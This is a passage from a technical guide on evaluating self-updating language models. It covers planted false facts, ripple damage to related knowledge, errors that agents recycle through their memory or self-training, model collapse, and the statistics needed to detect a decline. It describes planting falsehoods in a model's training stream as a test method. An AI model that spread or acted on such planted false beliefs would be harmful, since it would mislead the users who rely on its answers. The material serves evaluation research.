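| Other wrong answer, but the control copy is right | The falsehood had a side effect, or the runs differ by chance | Add a second control run |
| No answer | The model lost the fact, became more cautious, or broke down | Offer a choice of answers and read the raw output |
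| The answer names both values | The model partly absorbed the falsehood, or is reporting a disagreement | Ask it to choose one |
| "Leeds" returns after the model has learned of a real move to Manchester | The model lost the update, or read an old article | Search the log for later mentions of Leeds |
| No test recovers the fact | The fact is gone, or the tests can't reach it | No conclusive check exists |

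The evaluator should report the unclear cases separately instead of dividing them between absorption and forgetting. How these cases are classified doesn't affect the overall estimates of 12 and 40 points, which come from comparing the totals of the two runs.

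## Measuring damage to related facts

A false article can also make a model answer wrongly about related facts that no planted article targeted. Suppose an evaluator plants 100 falsehoods and the model absorbs 45 of them. Suppose also that each target has 20 related facts that the model knew at release, and that the false articles turn 3% of those 2,000 answers wrong. The articles then cause 60 collateral errors, more than the 45 absorbed falsehoods, and an evaluator who tests only the planted facts will miss all 60.

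A model can also pass a fact's own probe and still make errors involving that fact elsewhere. In the capital-guessing game described earlier, Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model switched from the true capital to the planted one in 63 games. In 26 of those games, the model had still preferred the true capital after training on the false one. Two truthful copies differed in the same way in only about three games.

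### Errors that follow from a falsehood and errors that don't

A model that wrongly places Tessaly's head office in Dublin should also place it in Ireland, because the second error follows logically from the first. A false belief can also affect quite distant topics. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained to believe in a different law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

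Training on new text can also cause errors that have no logical link to it. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on a fanciful text that associates joy with the color vermilion. Afterwards the model gave "vermilion" as the color of sand, human skin and polluted water. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that a model reused "79" for mammals' running speed after learning that they appeared 79 million years ago.

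To tell the two kinds apart, the evaluator can write down in advance what each related answer would be if the falsehood were true:

| Question | True answer | Answer if Tessaly were in Dublin | Model's answer | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is Tessaly's head office in? | United Kingdom | Ireland | Ireland | Follows from the falsehood |
| Which city is a rival company based in? | Bristol | Bristol | Dublin | No logical link |
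| When did Tessaly open? | 1987 | 1987 | 1979 | No logical link |

This also prevents a scoring mistake with true updates. If Tessaly really moves to Dublin, the right answer becomes "Ireland", and a model that still outputs "United Kingdom" has failed to update a related fact.

Sun and colleagues could predict errors like the vermilion one before training. Across 1,320 texts, these errors appeared mostly when the model had given the key word a probability below 0.001 in its context. The effect was much weaker for questions about other kinds of things, such as countries or jobs. An evaluator who plants a false city should therefore include questions about other cities, even for companies unrelated to Tessaly.

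Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer an explanation for such errors. They taught a model the countries of invented places. After it learned that "Bergadena" is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Their simplified account treats the model's memory as a grid that pairs an internal representation of each place with an answer. One training step on Bergadena then changes Milan's score for Greece by roughly

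learning rate × (strength of the push towards Greece) × (overlap between Bergadena and Milan)

The overlap measures how similarly the model represents the two names. With 10,000 invented places, accuracy on known facts fell 10.3 percentage points when their names resembled city names, but only 2.1 when they were random codes. With a million places, it fell 39 points with the city-like names and at most 4 with the random codes.

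### Choosing neighbours by distance

Researchers first studied ripple effects to see whether editing one fact also updated the related facts that should change with it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that prominent editing methods often failed to make these updates. It did not test whether distantly related facts stayed intact.

One way to sample those facts is to count steps in a graph where facts that share an entity are one step apart. The fact that Tessaly's head office is in Leeds is one step from the fact that Leeds is in the United Kingdom, and two steps from the fact that the United Kingdom's capital is London. The evaluator samples some facts at each distance and keeps those the release version answers correctly.

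The number of steps between two entities is a poor measure of how closely they are related when the path runs through a very well-connected entity. For example, two companies whose only connection is that both have head offices in the United States may be only a step or two apart.

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measure distance by comparing the text of Wikipedia articles instead. This needs no hand-built graph, but it can confuse different senses of a word. For the herbicide Agent Orange, the nearest article was about an album of the same name, and the sixth-nearest was about blood oranges. The researchers tested eight methods for removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model. All eight did the most damage near the removed topic.

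### The FACTPROP study

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, used a graph called FACTPROP to trace the damage from single false facts. A language model proposed the graph's facts, and a program checked them against Wikidata. The graph contains 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. The dataset's page, *FACTPROP*, lists 75,357 of these facts as inverse links, which may restate other facts in reverse, so the number of distinct facts could be closer to 357,000.

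The researchers replaced true answers with false ones, such as Lyon instead of Paris as the capital of France. For each change, they trained a LoRA on 650 question-answer pairs. Of these, 150 taught the false fact, 400 covered neutral facts from distant parts of the graph, and 100 covered topics outside the graph. They tested four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters.

After each update, they sampled up to 30 other facts at each distance from one to five and calculated the flip rate:

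flip rate = (facts right before the update and wrong after it) / (facts right before the update)

The flip rate is one minus the retention measure used earlier, calculated separately for each distance. If the model knew 24 of the 30 facts at distance two and now gets six of those 24 wrong, the flip rate at that distance is 25%.

The flip rate was 36.0% over about 139,000 cases. By model, it was 37.7% for Qwen3.5-2B, 52.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, 33.6% for Qwen3.6-27B and 21.3% for Gemma-4-31B. Losing a third of nearby knowledge would be alarming if one false fact were the cause.

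#### Distance and popularity

Zhang and colleagues give exact figures by distance for only one model, Qwen3.5-9B, from a comparison that used 30 updates. They count a fact as popular if many facts in the graph share its answer. Ten of the updates changed popular facts, ten changed rare ones, and ten changed facts in between.

| Distance | All updates | Popular fact changed | Rare fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
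| 1 | 93.9% | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 85.3% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 77.0% | 81.6% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 74.9% | 81.1% |
| 5 | 74.6% | 73.6% | 77.4% |

The damage rate falls after the first step but is still very high at the fifth. These rates are far above the 52.4% for the same model in the larger analysis, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The researchers conclude that facts with popular answers are more likely to flip, which held in all four models. They also conclude that changing a popular fact does more damage to other facts, and they describe this pattern as clearest in Qwen3.5-9B. But in the table above, changing a rare fact did more damage at every distance except the second, with averages of 85.1% for rare facts and 80.5% for popular ones. With ten updates in each group, neither direction is well established. *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*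 does suggest, for a different updating method, that editing subjects linked to many objects may cause extensive side effects.

Lucky guesses, which can create a false decline, could explain part of the first conclusion. Each fact was tested only once before the update, and a model that doesn't know where a company is based is more likely to guess correctly if the answer is a common one, such as "United States". Kaplan and colleagues guard against this by testing each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt and keeping only facts that the model consistently gets right.

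#### Similar names

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply confusing similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps. They scored how similar the spellings in each pair were, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

| Name similarity | Share of pairs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 27.5% | 35.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 62.5% | 35.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 9.2% | 39.2% |
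| 0.8 and above | 0.8% | 63.5% |

Among facts at the same distance from the same update, name similarity had almost no correlation with flipping. Facts with very similar names were more likely to flip, but they were too rare to explain the overall result.

This rules out similar spelling, but not the kind of overlap that Kaplan and colleagues describe. "Bergadena" and "Milan" are spelled very differently, yet the model represents both as cities. To test for that overlap, an evaluator would have to compare the model's internal representations of the two entities.

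### Did the false facts cause the flips?

A model that has become worse at everything will also get related facts wrong. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues set aside 50 factual questions unrelated to the updates. They explain that a stable score on these questions would rule out a general collapse, and their appendix describes how they chose the questions. But they don't report a score in the main text or the appendix.

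Some of their other results point towards general damage. They trained models on batches of 100 false facts from CounterFact and tested them on questions that shared no entity with those facts. Qwen3.5-9B's answers still flipped on 89.9% of these questions, and Gemma-4-31B's on 76.5%. On another dataset, MQuAKE-CF, the rates were 89.7% for Qwen and 9.3% for Gemma. In three of the four cases, the models lost most of what they had known about unconnected entities.

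Their remedy also fits this explanation. During each update, they penalized the model for changing its answers to 100 "anchor" questions about popular facts. This reduced the average flip rate for Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8% to 68.0%, even though the anchors shared no path with the facts around the update. Randomly chosen anchors reduced it to 74.7%. The researchers suggest that popular facts share internal pathways with many others, which could also be true.

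The study also lacks a control run in which a model is trained only on the neutral material. About 77% of the training questions in each update were unrelated to the false fact, but every reported run included a false fact. We therefore can't determine from the published results how much of the 36% flip rate comes from the false fact and how much from the other training.

Kaplan and colleagues ran a control of this kind. A model trained only on facts it already knew still got 95.8% of other known facts right, compared with 78.0% when the training also included facts new to it. This suggests that the neutral questions in FACTPROP would do little harm if the models already knew the answers. But Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the models knew them, and true facts can also cause flips if they are new to a model. A better-matched control would keep all 650 questions and replace the 150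 false answers with true ones.

Comparisons within a single updated model are more reliable, because the neutral training affected every fact in it. In the table above, the flip rate is 19 points higher at distance one than at distance five. That gap could be damage specific to the false fact, if the facts at each distance are equally easy to lose. The other 75 points could be general damage. Similarly, popular answers may well be more fragile, but they might be just as fragile after training on harmless text.

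### What a flip rate leaves out

The flip rate depends heavily on the updating method. In *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026), AI models edited a smaller model's weights directly, without training it. The smaller model had originally answered 2,288 control questions correctly, including some about nearby facts. It kept between 2,060 and 2,288 of those answers, depending on the editor, for flip rates of 0% to 10%. But after the edits that produced the 0% flip rate, the model met only 85 of the editing targets, down from 104 before. A flip rate is therefore informative only alongside a measure of whether the update worked.

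A flip rate also does not count gains or record what the wrong answers were. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught an 8-billion-parameter model different numbers of new facts. The model got worse on 24.5% of the tested facts after ten new facts and on 23.5% after 3,000. It improved on 2.1% and 22.2% respectively, partly because the test included the facts it had just learned.

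After learning only ten facts, the model answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times out of about 210,000. It also stopped declining to answer, which it had originally done about 15% of the time. This kind of collapse would show up in a count of the most frequent wrong answers, but not in a flip rate alone.

Some flips may also reflect hidden facts of the kind described earlier, because Zhang and colleagues used only one wording for each fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that a model could retrieve a fact through one form of question but not another.

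### Sampling by popularity and distance

If popular facts are more fragile, a sample's flip rate depends on how many of them it contains. Facts at different distances may also differ in popularity, which would make an effect of popularity look like an effect of distance. The evaluator should therefore sample popular and rare facts separately at every distance.

For each of the 100 planted falsehoods in the example stream, the evaluator could choose one fact with a popular answer and one with a rare answer at each of the first three distances. That makes 600 probes, or 100 for each combination of popularity and distance. A flip rate of 10% in one group would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Another 200 probes could ask the same kind of question about unconnected entities, such as the head offices of other companies, to catch errors like the vermilion one. The evaluator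 can check for general damage with the 500 untouched facts already in the reference key.

None of these related facts should appear in the stream, because they would act as reminders. When a rare fact has few neighbours, the evaluator should leave the remaining slots empty instead of filling them with popular facts.

How often users meet an error depends on how often they ask about each group of facts, which an average over equal groups ignores. If 20% of popular facts and 8% of rare ones flip, the plain average is 14%. But if 80% of users' questions are about popular facts, the average weighted by questions is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 8%, or 17.6%.

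## Measuring errors the model learns from its own output

In the earlier example, the model's summary of the British microscope industry mistakenly placed Tessaly in Sheffield. Suppose the software stores that summary. A week later, a user asks for a list of manufacturers in Yorkshire. The software retrieves the summary, and the model copies "Tessaly (Sheffield)" into the list, which the software also stores. If the model is also trained on its own writing, the next update makes it more likely to place Tessaly in Sheffield. Soon several documents agree on the location, although they all derive from one mistake.

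A recycled error like this is hard to trace with the methods described so far, because nobody planted it and a search of the articles the model has read finds no link between Tessaly and Sheffield. It also adds directly to the compounding rate b, and an evaluator can observe it forming only in a closed loop.

### Changing what comes back

To measure recycled errors, the evaluator can run copies of the model that differ only in what returns to them. Here are invented results for 1,000 facts that the model knew at release:

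| What returns to the model | Right answers at update 300 |
|---|---|
| Its own summaries | 880 |
| The same summaries, with false statements corrected | 915 |
| Unrelated text of the same length | 905 |

Recycled errors reduced the number of correct answers by 35, the difference between the first two rows. The loop as a whole reduced it by only 25, because the true statements in the summaries also helped the model retain facts it might otherwise have lost. An evaluator who only cut the return path, as in the third row, would therefore underestimate the damage from recycled errors. The second row may slightly overestimate it, since every correction adds a true statement to the material. Deleting the false statements instead of correcting them gives a useful second estimate.

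The evaluator can also record which earlier items were in the model's input when it wrote each new one. In the example, this record shows that the input for the Yorkshire list included the summary, but the model might have written "Sheffield" anyway. To check, the evaluator restores the checkpoint from just before the list, removes the summary and has the model write the list ten more times. If "Sheffield" appears in nine lists out of ten with the summary and in none without it, the summary was the cause.

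This kind of record works well for stored notes but is much less useful for training, because once a summary has changed the weights, it could influence everything the model writes afterwards.

### Replacing stored solutions with correct ones

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the first of these methods on AI agents with a memory of past tasks. For each new task, the software finds the most similar earlier ones and shows the agent its own handling of them. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another predicts the path a car should take, and a third identifies attacks on networked devices. The researchers ran each agent on 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, and compared four rules for what to store. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

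| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Solutions an AI judge approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Solutions that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing, while strict selection was the best policy for all three agents. But the strict check used the answer key, which a deployed product doesn't have. The AI judge, a more realistic check, nearly doubled the success of the health-records agent but made the driving agent perform worse than it did with a fixed memory.

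The more a new task resembled the one these agents retrieved from memory, the more their new solution tended to resemble the old solution, whether or not it was right.

The table alone doesn't show that stored errors caused the differences, because the policies also changed how many examples the agent had and which ones it retrieved. The driving agent finished with 2,125 records when it stored everything and 1,178 under strict selection. Xiong and colleagues therefore ran an error-free comparison, giving the agent the same retrieved examples for each driving task but replacing each path it had predicted with the correct one. The number of examples and their similarity to the task stayed the same, so any difference in success comes from the errors in the stored paths.

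The error-free version did better from the start under every policy. The gap then widened when the agent stored everything or relied on the AI judge. It narrowed under strict selection, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own stored paths than with the correct ones.

Recycling would widen the gap, but so could the growth of the memory. As the memory grows, the software finds closer matches, which the agent copies more faithfully. The same share of bad examples could therefore do more harm later in the run, even if the agent weren't making any more errors. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by tracking the share of retrieved examples that are wrong. If that share rises during the run, errors are accumulating.

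In another test, Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the driving agent's initial examples, and performance dropped within 500 tasks. This happened even with a fixed memory, which the agent never adds to. The test shows that bad examples hurt performance, but it can't show that the resulting errors cause more errors.

The researchers also tried deleting records that had led to poor results when the agent reused them. When the answer key determined which results were poor, the health-records agent improved from 38.9% to 42.7%. When the AI judge determined this, the network agent fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A weak judge can do harm both by admitting bad records and by deleting good ones.

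### Rules that come back after deletion

Many agents also store general rules that they infer from past attempts. An agent might wrongly conclude that it has to search every cabinet to find a microwave. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways such a mistake can last. In propagation, the agent retrieves the rule and follows it again. In reproduction, following the rule leaves a record of a long search through cabinets, and the agent later infers the same rule from that record. Deleting the original rule stops its direct reuse, but the record and any rules already inferred from it remain.

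In each of their experiment's ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. In both versions below, the agent kept records of its attempts and could write guidance for the current task. One version discarded the guidance after use, and the other stored it for later tasks. The figures are success rates after the tenth round, averaged over three runs.

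| Model and type of task | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

The 28-point gap in the first row is far larger than the variation between runs. Llama-4-Scout scored 29.3% on the household tasks with no memory, so an agent that kept its guidance gained nothing from 500 training attempts. This is also the largest of the four gaps, and Qwen's gap on the same tasks was only 3.3 points.

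It is less clear that false rules caused the gap. In a separate shopping test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 vet the rules and gave the approved ones to the version that normally discards its guidance. Its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. GPT-5.5 may have missed some errors, but a drop of this size suggests that even sound rules can hurt when the agent applies them to the wrong task. In another test, which had 30 tasks, Qwen succeeded 40% of the time with correct written instructions, 23% with none and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. It failed about one more task with wrong instructions than with none.

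#### Tracing rules to their parents

Wang and colleagues look for reproduction more directly in their appendices. For each recorded attempt, they list the stored rules that were in the agent's context at the time. When the agent later draws a new rule from a set of attempts, they count all the rules listed for those attempts as the new rule's parents.

They then flag rules that look harmful. They flag a rule if the agent retrieved it in at least three test tasks and its success rate on those tasks was at least five percentage points lower than on the other test tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks.

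This is suggestive, but a flagged rule isn't necessarily false. A correct rule will look harmful if the agent retrieves it mainly for hard tasks. Rules inferred from attempts at those tasks will look harmful too, which would produce the same pattern between parents and descendants. A rule retrieved only three times can also be flagged because of one unlucky failure. The researchers don't report how many rules were in each group, and they had not checked the totals against the detailed logs.

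They also break down the chance that a single round of rule-writing adds a flagged rule to memory when its source records have a flagged parent:

q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the source records have a flagged parent, α is the chance that the new rule then gets a flag, and η is the chance that the software stores it. If these are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 16%. The formula is useful for deciding where to intervene, since a filter that rejected every flagged rule would reduce η to zero. It doesn't show that errors multiply from one round to the next, because that also depends on how quickly the agent corrects or deletes them. Wang and colleagues say their analysis does not establish that decline is inevitable.

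Planting and then deleting errors would be a stronger test. For example, the evaluator could put 100 false notes into the memory at update 40, including one that places Tessaly in Sheffield, and delete them at update 60 while keeping the records of what the model wrote in between. If 12 of the false claims reappear in new notes after update 60, compared with one in a control copy that never had the false notes, the model relearned about 11 of them from its own output.

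### False claims that survive rewriting

Some agents keep a single running summary instead of separate notes. After each step, the model rewrites the summary from the previous version and its latest observation. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed two false claims through one such run. According to the summary, the agent was in the bathroom and a metal pot contained an unknown substance, but the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty.

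The next observation contradicted both claims. The model corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot through several more rewrites, even though it observed an empty pot before each one. The claim eventually became vague and then disappeared, but the summary never stated that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the location became wrong again.

An evaluator should count these outcomes separately. Fixing an error that persists requires a better way of using new evidence, while an error that recurs after a correction may still have a source somewhere in the system. A claim that disappears without being corrected could return, because nothing in the summary contradicts it. Choi and colleagues chose this run after seeing that it showed the problem, so it can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

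The count should include true claims as well as false ones. Suppose a summary contains 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and after a rewrite it has 40 true and 5 false. The share of true claims has risen from 80% to 89%, but the agent has lost half of its true claims.

Choi and colleagues also compared several ways of training the model that writes the summaries. The best method raised task scores, but the researchers don't conclude that its summaries were more accurate, partly because the same weights also choose the agent's actions.

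Their caution applies to all the agent studies in this section, because task success is only a proxy for factual accuracy. An agent can complete a task while holding a false belief about a pot it never needs, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to its memory. For example, an agent asked to arrange a video call with Tessaly can succeed whichever city its notes give for the head office. To test factual accuracy, the evaluator should check the claims in the memory against the reference key and ask the model the usual probes.

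### Harm and ordinary variation

Agents given the same task twice don't always get the same result, so a new failure is weak evidence that memory did harm. To account for this, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, ran each task three times without memory and took the majority result as the baseline. They then measured two rates. Gain is the share of tasks failed at baseline that the agent solves with memory, and regression is the share of tasks solved at baseline that it fails with memory.

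In a rerun without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. With a memory of short lessons from past runs, it failed 6.5% of them. The agent was therefore more consistent when it had the lessons, but without the rerun, the 6.5% would have looked like damage from memory.

Memory can still cause individual failures when the overall failure rate is low. Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures by agents with various kinds of memory, all on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. An AI judge traced 184 of them (52%) to a stored item the agent had followed. In 70 of those 184 cases the item was wrong, and in most of the others the agent misused a valid item or applied it where it didn't belong. The judge relied on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the failure.

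In one household task, the model drew the wrong lesson that the task was complete once the object was next to the lit lamp, although the run it learned from showed otherwise. Lee and colleagues built a memory system, WikiTrace, that links each lesson to its original run so that the agent can check it. WikiTrace reduced regression from 6.5% to 4.5%, and failures traced to wrong or misapplied lessons fell from 26 to 13.

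The memory in this study was built once, from runs without memory, and never changed during the tests. The results therefore cover only the first pass through the loop, in which an agent misreads its own experience and acts on the mistake. To see whether the harm grows, an evaluator would have to let the agent keep adding lessons and measure both rates at each checkpoint.

### When self-play corrects a false belief

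A model can also train on problems it writes for itself, which researchers call self-play. This could remove errors or reinforce them, depending on where the answers come from. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) planted a misreading in a model with 4 billion weights, so that it took "at most 9" to mean "less than 9". In each round, the model wrote programming problems and tried each one eight times. The training program kept the problems that the model solved between one and seven times, and trained the model on the solutions that matched the answer key.

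A problem can directly correct the misreading only if it meets three conditions:

- The misreading gives the wrong answer to it.
- The answer key doesn't contain the same mistake.
- The model sometimes gets it right, because otherwise there is no correct solution to train on.

The source of the key made the largest difference. When the key came from running the model's own program, the share of correct answers on test questions never rose above 3%, because the model had written the misreading into the program. When a copy of the model from before the misreading was planted wrote the program instead, the share rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds, depending on the run.

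Running the code corrected some of the model's errors about how Python works. The original model usually answered as if Python rounds 54.5 up to 55, but Python rounds it to the even number, 54. The share of answers with this error fell from about 61% to 4%. However, running a program can't establish whether it answers the question someone asked.

Even with a correct answer key, training did little to correct a second planted misreading, in which the model counted "the k-th smallest" from zero. The model made this mistake on almost every attempt, so it produced no correct solutions to most of the relevant problems, and the program discarded those problems. After six rounds in one run, the model still gave the mistaken answer 96% of the time. This kind of training may be least able to correct the errors a model makes most consistently.

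#### A correction that brings a new error

Correcting "at most" also led the model to make a different mistake. Here are two versions of the question "How many values are at most 9?":

| List | Correct answer | With the misreading | With the new mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 9, 12 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4, 7, 10, 12 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The model had begun to include the next value above the limit when the limit wasn't in the list. After six rounds of the run with the most successful correction, it answered 88% of the first kind of question correctly, but it overcounted on 46% of answers to the second kind, up from 7%. A test with only the first kind would have made the correction look almost completely successful.

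The training problems could have contributed to this. Only 4 of the 10,924 problems about "at most" left the limit out of the list, so both the correct rule and the new mistake fitted almost all of them. Chauhan and colleagues then asked the planted model to write problems that left the limit out, and it produced none in the 2,061 attempts they could check. They don't claim to have shown the cause, because the model's reasoning in some of the training solutions also contained the new mistake.

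The main lesson for a self-updating product is that if the current version of the model filters its own output for accuracy before training, its errors will pass the filter. The release version is better at filtering out errors learned since release, but it shares any older errors with the current version and will also reject true news. In the experiment, the researchers knew that the earlier copy didn't have the planted misreading. Developers rarely know this about real errors, so the improvement from 3% to as much as 58% is probably better than they should expect.

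### Model collapse

Much of the concern about models learning from their own output began with research on model collapse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before, and found that the models gradually lost information about the original data (recounted in He, Xu and Cheng, 2025, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*).

In a simple case, a model draws n numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeats the process with the new curve. Each repetition multiplies the expected variance by (n − 1)/n. With 100 numbers per generation, 37% of the expected variance is left after 100 generations, because rare values keep dropping out of the sample. With 10,000 numbers, 99% is left. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise concludes that forgetting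 is slow in simple distributions when the samples are large.

Later work showed that keeping real data prevents collapse in the settings studied. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the error stayed bounded. He and colleagues consider a case closer to a self-updating product, in which new real data arrive in every round. Suppose each round combines equal amounts of real and generated data to estimate an average, with weight w on the real data and 1 − w on the generated data. The error variance then settles at

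[w² + (1 − w)²] / [1 − (1 − w)²]

times the variance from using only that round's real data. When w is 0.1 the factor is 4.3, and when w is 0.5 it is 0.67. It has no limit as w approaches zero, which is the case of collapse. He and colleagues find that the best weight is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and at that weight the factor is also 0.618. Some generated data can therefore improve the estimate, because it carries over information from earlier rounds.

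This remedy depends on the new data being independent of the model. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, points out that people write the new text, and they increasingly ask models instead of finding things out themselves. If the model tells a user that Tessaly is in Sheffield and the user repeats it on a website, the error returns to the model as apparently real data.

### Facts apart from fluency

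Many collapse experiments measure the range of a model's vocabulary or how well it predicts human text. A model could do well on both and still give wrong answers. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models kept writing grammatical, confident text after their factual accuracy had begun to fall. In the paper's own small test, however, training on text that included generated material caused no measurable loss of accuracy. That material did not come from many successive generations of models, so the test does not show the long-run effect.

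Le measured factual accuracy directly, using 2,000 fictional facts that changed at a set rate. Each generation of a small language model learned from a mix of new text about the fictional world and text the previous generation had written. The faster the facts changed, the fewer questions the models answered correctly and the more often they gave an answer that had once been true.

Le explains the results with an equation for the share of facts that are right in the long run:

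φ / [1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u)]

The new text supplies a fact with probability φ. If it doesn't, the generated text passes the fact on with probability σ, and the fact has since changed with probability u. With φ at 0.3 and σ at 0.9, the models get 81% of the facts right if nothing changes. If 5% of facts change in each generation, the models get 75% right, and a companion equation gives about 6% outdated answers. If φ is zero and σ is below 1, the share of correct answers eventually falls to zero. For facts of medium and low frequency, Le measured φ and σ when facts didn't change, then predicted the results when they did to within 3 percentage points on average.

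Le also compared models that inherited the previous generation's weights with models that restarted from the original weights. Those that inherited weights retained more facts when the world stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when it changed. Most self-updating models inherit their weights, so a test on unchanging facts alone would make them look better than they are.

Starting again from the original weights can also show where an error persists. *SIGMA* (2026) describes an experiment that restarted from the same base model in each of 50 generations, so that changes in the weights couldn't accumulate. The model's outputs still became slightly less varied, which suggests the recycled text was the cause. An evaluator could test facts the same way, by training a fresh copy of the release version at each checkpoint on only the latest batch of the model's own writing. If the retrained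 copy answers "Sheffield", that batch is enough to pass on the error. If it answers "Leeds" while the continuously updated model answers "Sheffield", the error more likely persists in the inherited weights.

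## Deciding whether a decline is real

Every comparison described so far, such as a planted run against its control, compares two counts of wrong answers. The counts will differ somewhat even if the falsehoods had no effect, because they also depend on which facts the evaluator picked and the order in which the model learned, and because the model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. The evaluator therefore needs to know how large a difference chance could produce.

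### How many probes a comparison needs

Suppose two runs get shares p₁ and p₂ of their probes wrong, and the evaluator asks different probes in each. The number of independent probes needed per run is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five. Together they contribute a factor of about 7.85.

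In the earlier model of compounding errors, the wrong share at update 20 was 0.4418% with compounding and 0.3992% without. The term in square brackets is 0.00837 and the squared difference is 0.000000181, so n is about 363,000. Rounding the rates to 0.44% and 0.40% first would give 410,000, because the difference between them is so small. At update 300 the shares are 28.5% and 5.8%, and the formula gives 40. A common variant, which assumes equal rates when setting the false-alarm limit, gives 43, so 45 is reasonable to plan for. Running the test to update 300 instead of update 20, 15 times as long, cuts the number of probes by a factor of about 8,000.

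Asking the same probes in both runs usually helps, because a fact that is easy to lose in one run tends to be easy to lose in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing such runs question by question. If u is the share of probes wrong only in the first run and v the share wrong only in the second, the number needed is

n = 7.85 × [u + v − (u − v)²] / (u − v)²

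The saving depends on how far the wrong answers overlap. At update 20 it looks like this:

| Wrong answers without compounding that are also wrong with it | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| No more than chance | 363,000 |
| Half | 191,000 |
| All | 18,400 |

Pairing helps less when the runs differ a lot. In the earlier example of 200 facts, the control copy got 176 right and the planted copy got 96, a difference of 40 percentage points. The standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is 4.2 points without pairing and 3.6 with it. The paired 95% confidence interval is 33 to 47 points.

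Asking each question several times and averaging the results also makes a real decline easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison is significant. Using both pairing and averaging reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging can't remove the luck involved in choosing the questions, though.

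### Probes that fail together

These formulas count independent probes. If ten probes concern Tessaly and one bad update damages most of what the model knows about the company, all ten may fail at once, and the evaluator has learned little more than one probe would have shown. With m probes per group and a correlation of ρ between answers in the same group, n probes are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

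independent ones. For example, 1,000 probes about 200 companies, five for each, are worth only 333 if ρ is 0.5.

Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, the standard error increased by just 10%.

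An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole groups:

1. Put probes that could fail together in the same group, such as all the wordings of a question, all the facts about a company, or a planted falsehood and its related facts.
2. Draw groups at random until there are as many as in the original set. A group can come up more than once, so others will be missing.
3. Take all the answers in the drawn groups, from both runs, and calculate the difference in accuracy.
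4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Metales and Grabenheinrich resampled whole invented people in this way when they measured how well their contradiction filter separated lies from new facts. The interval was 0.79 to 0.87, the same as when they resampled single claims. An evaluator has to calculate the interval both ways to know whether grouping changes it.

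### Repeating the whole run

Even a million probes describe only the run that produced them. Another run with a different random seed, or with the same articles in another order, might lose different facts. The variance of an estimated loss is roughly
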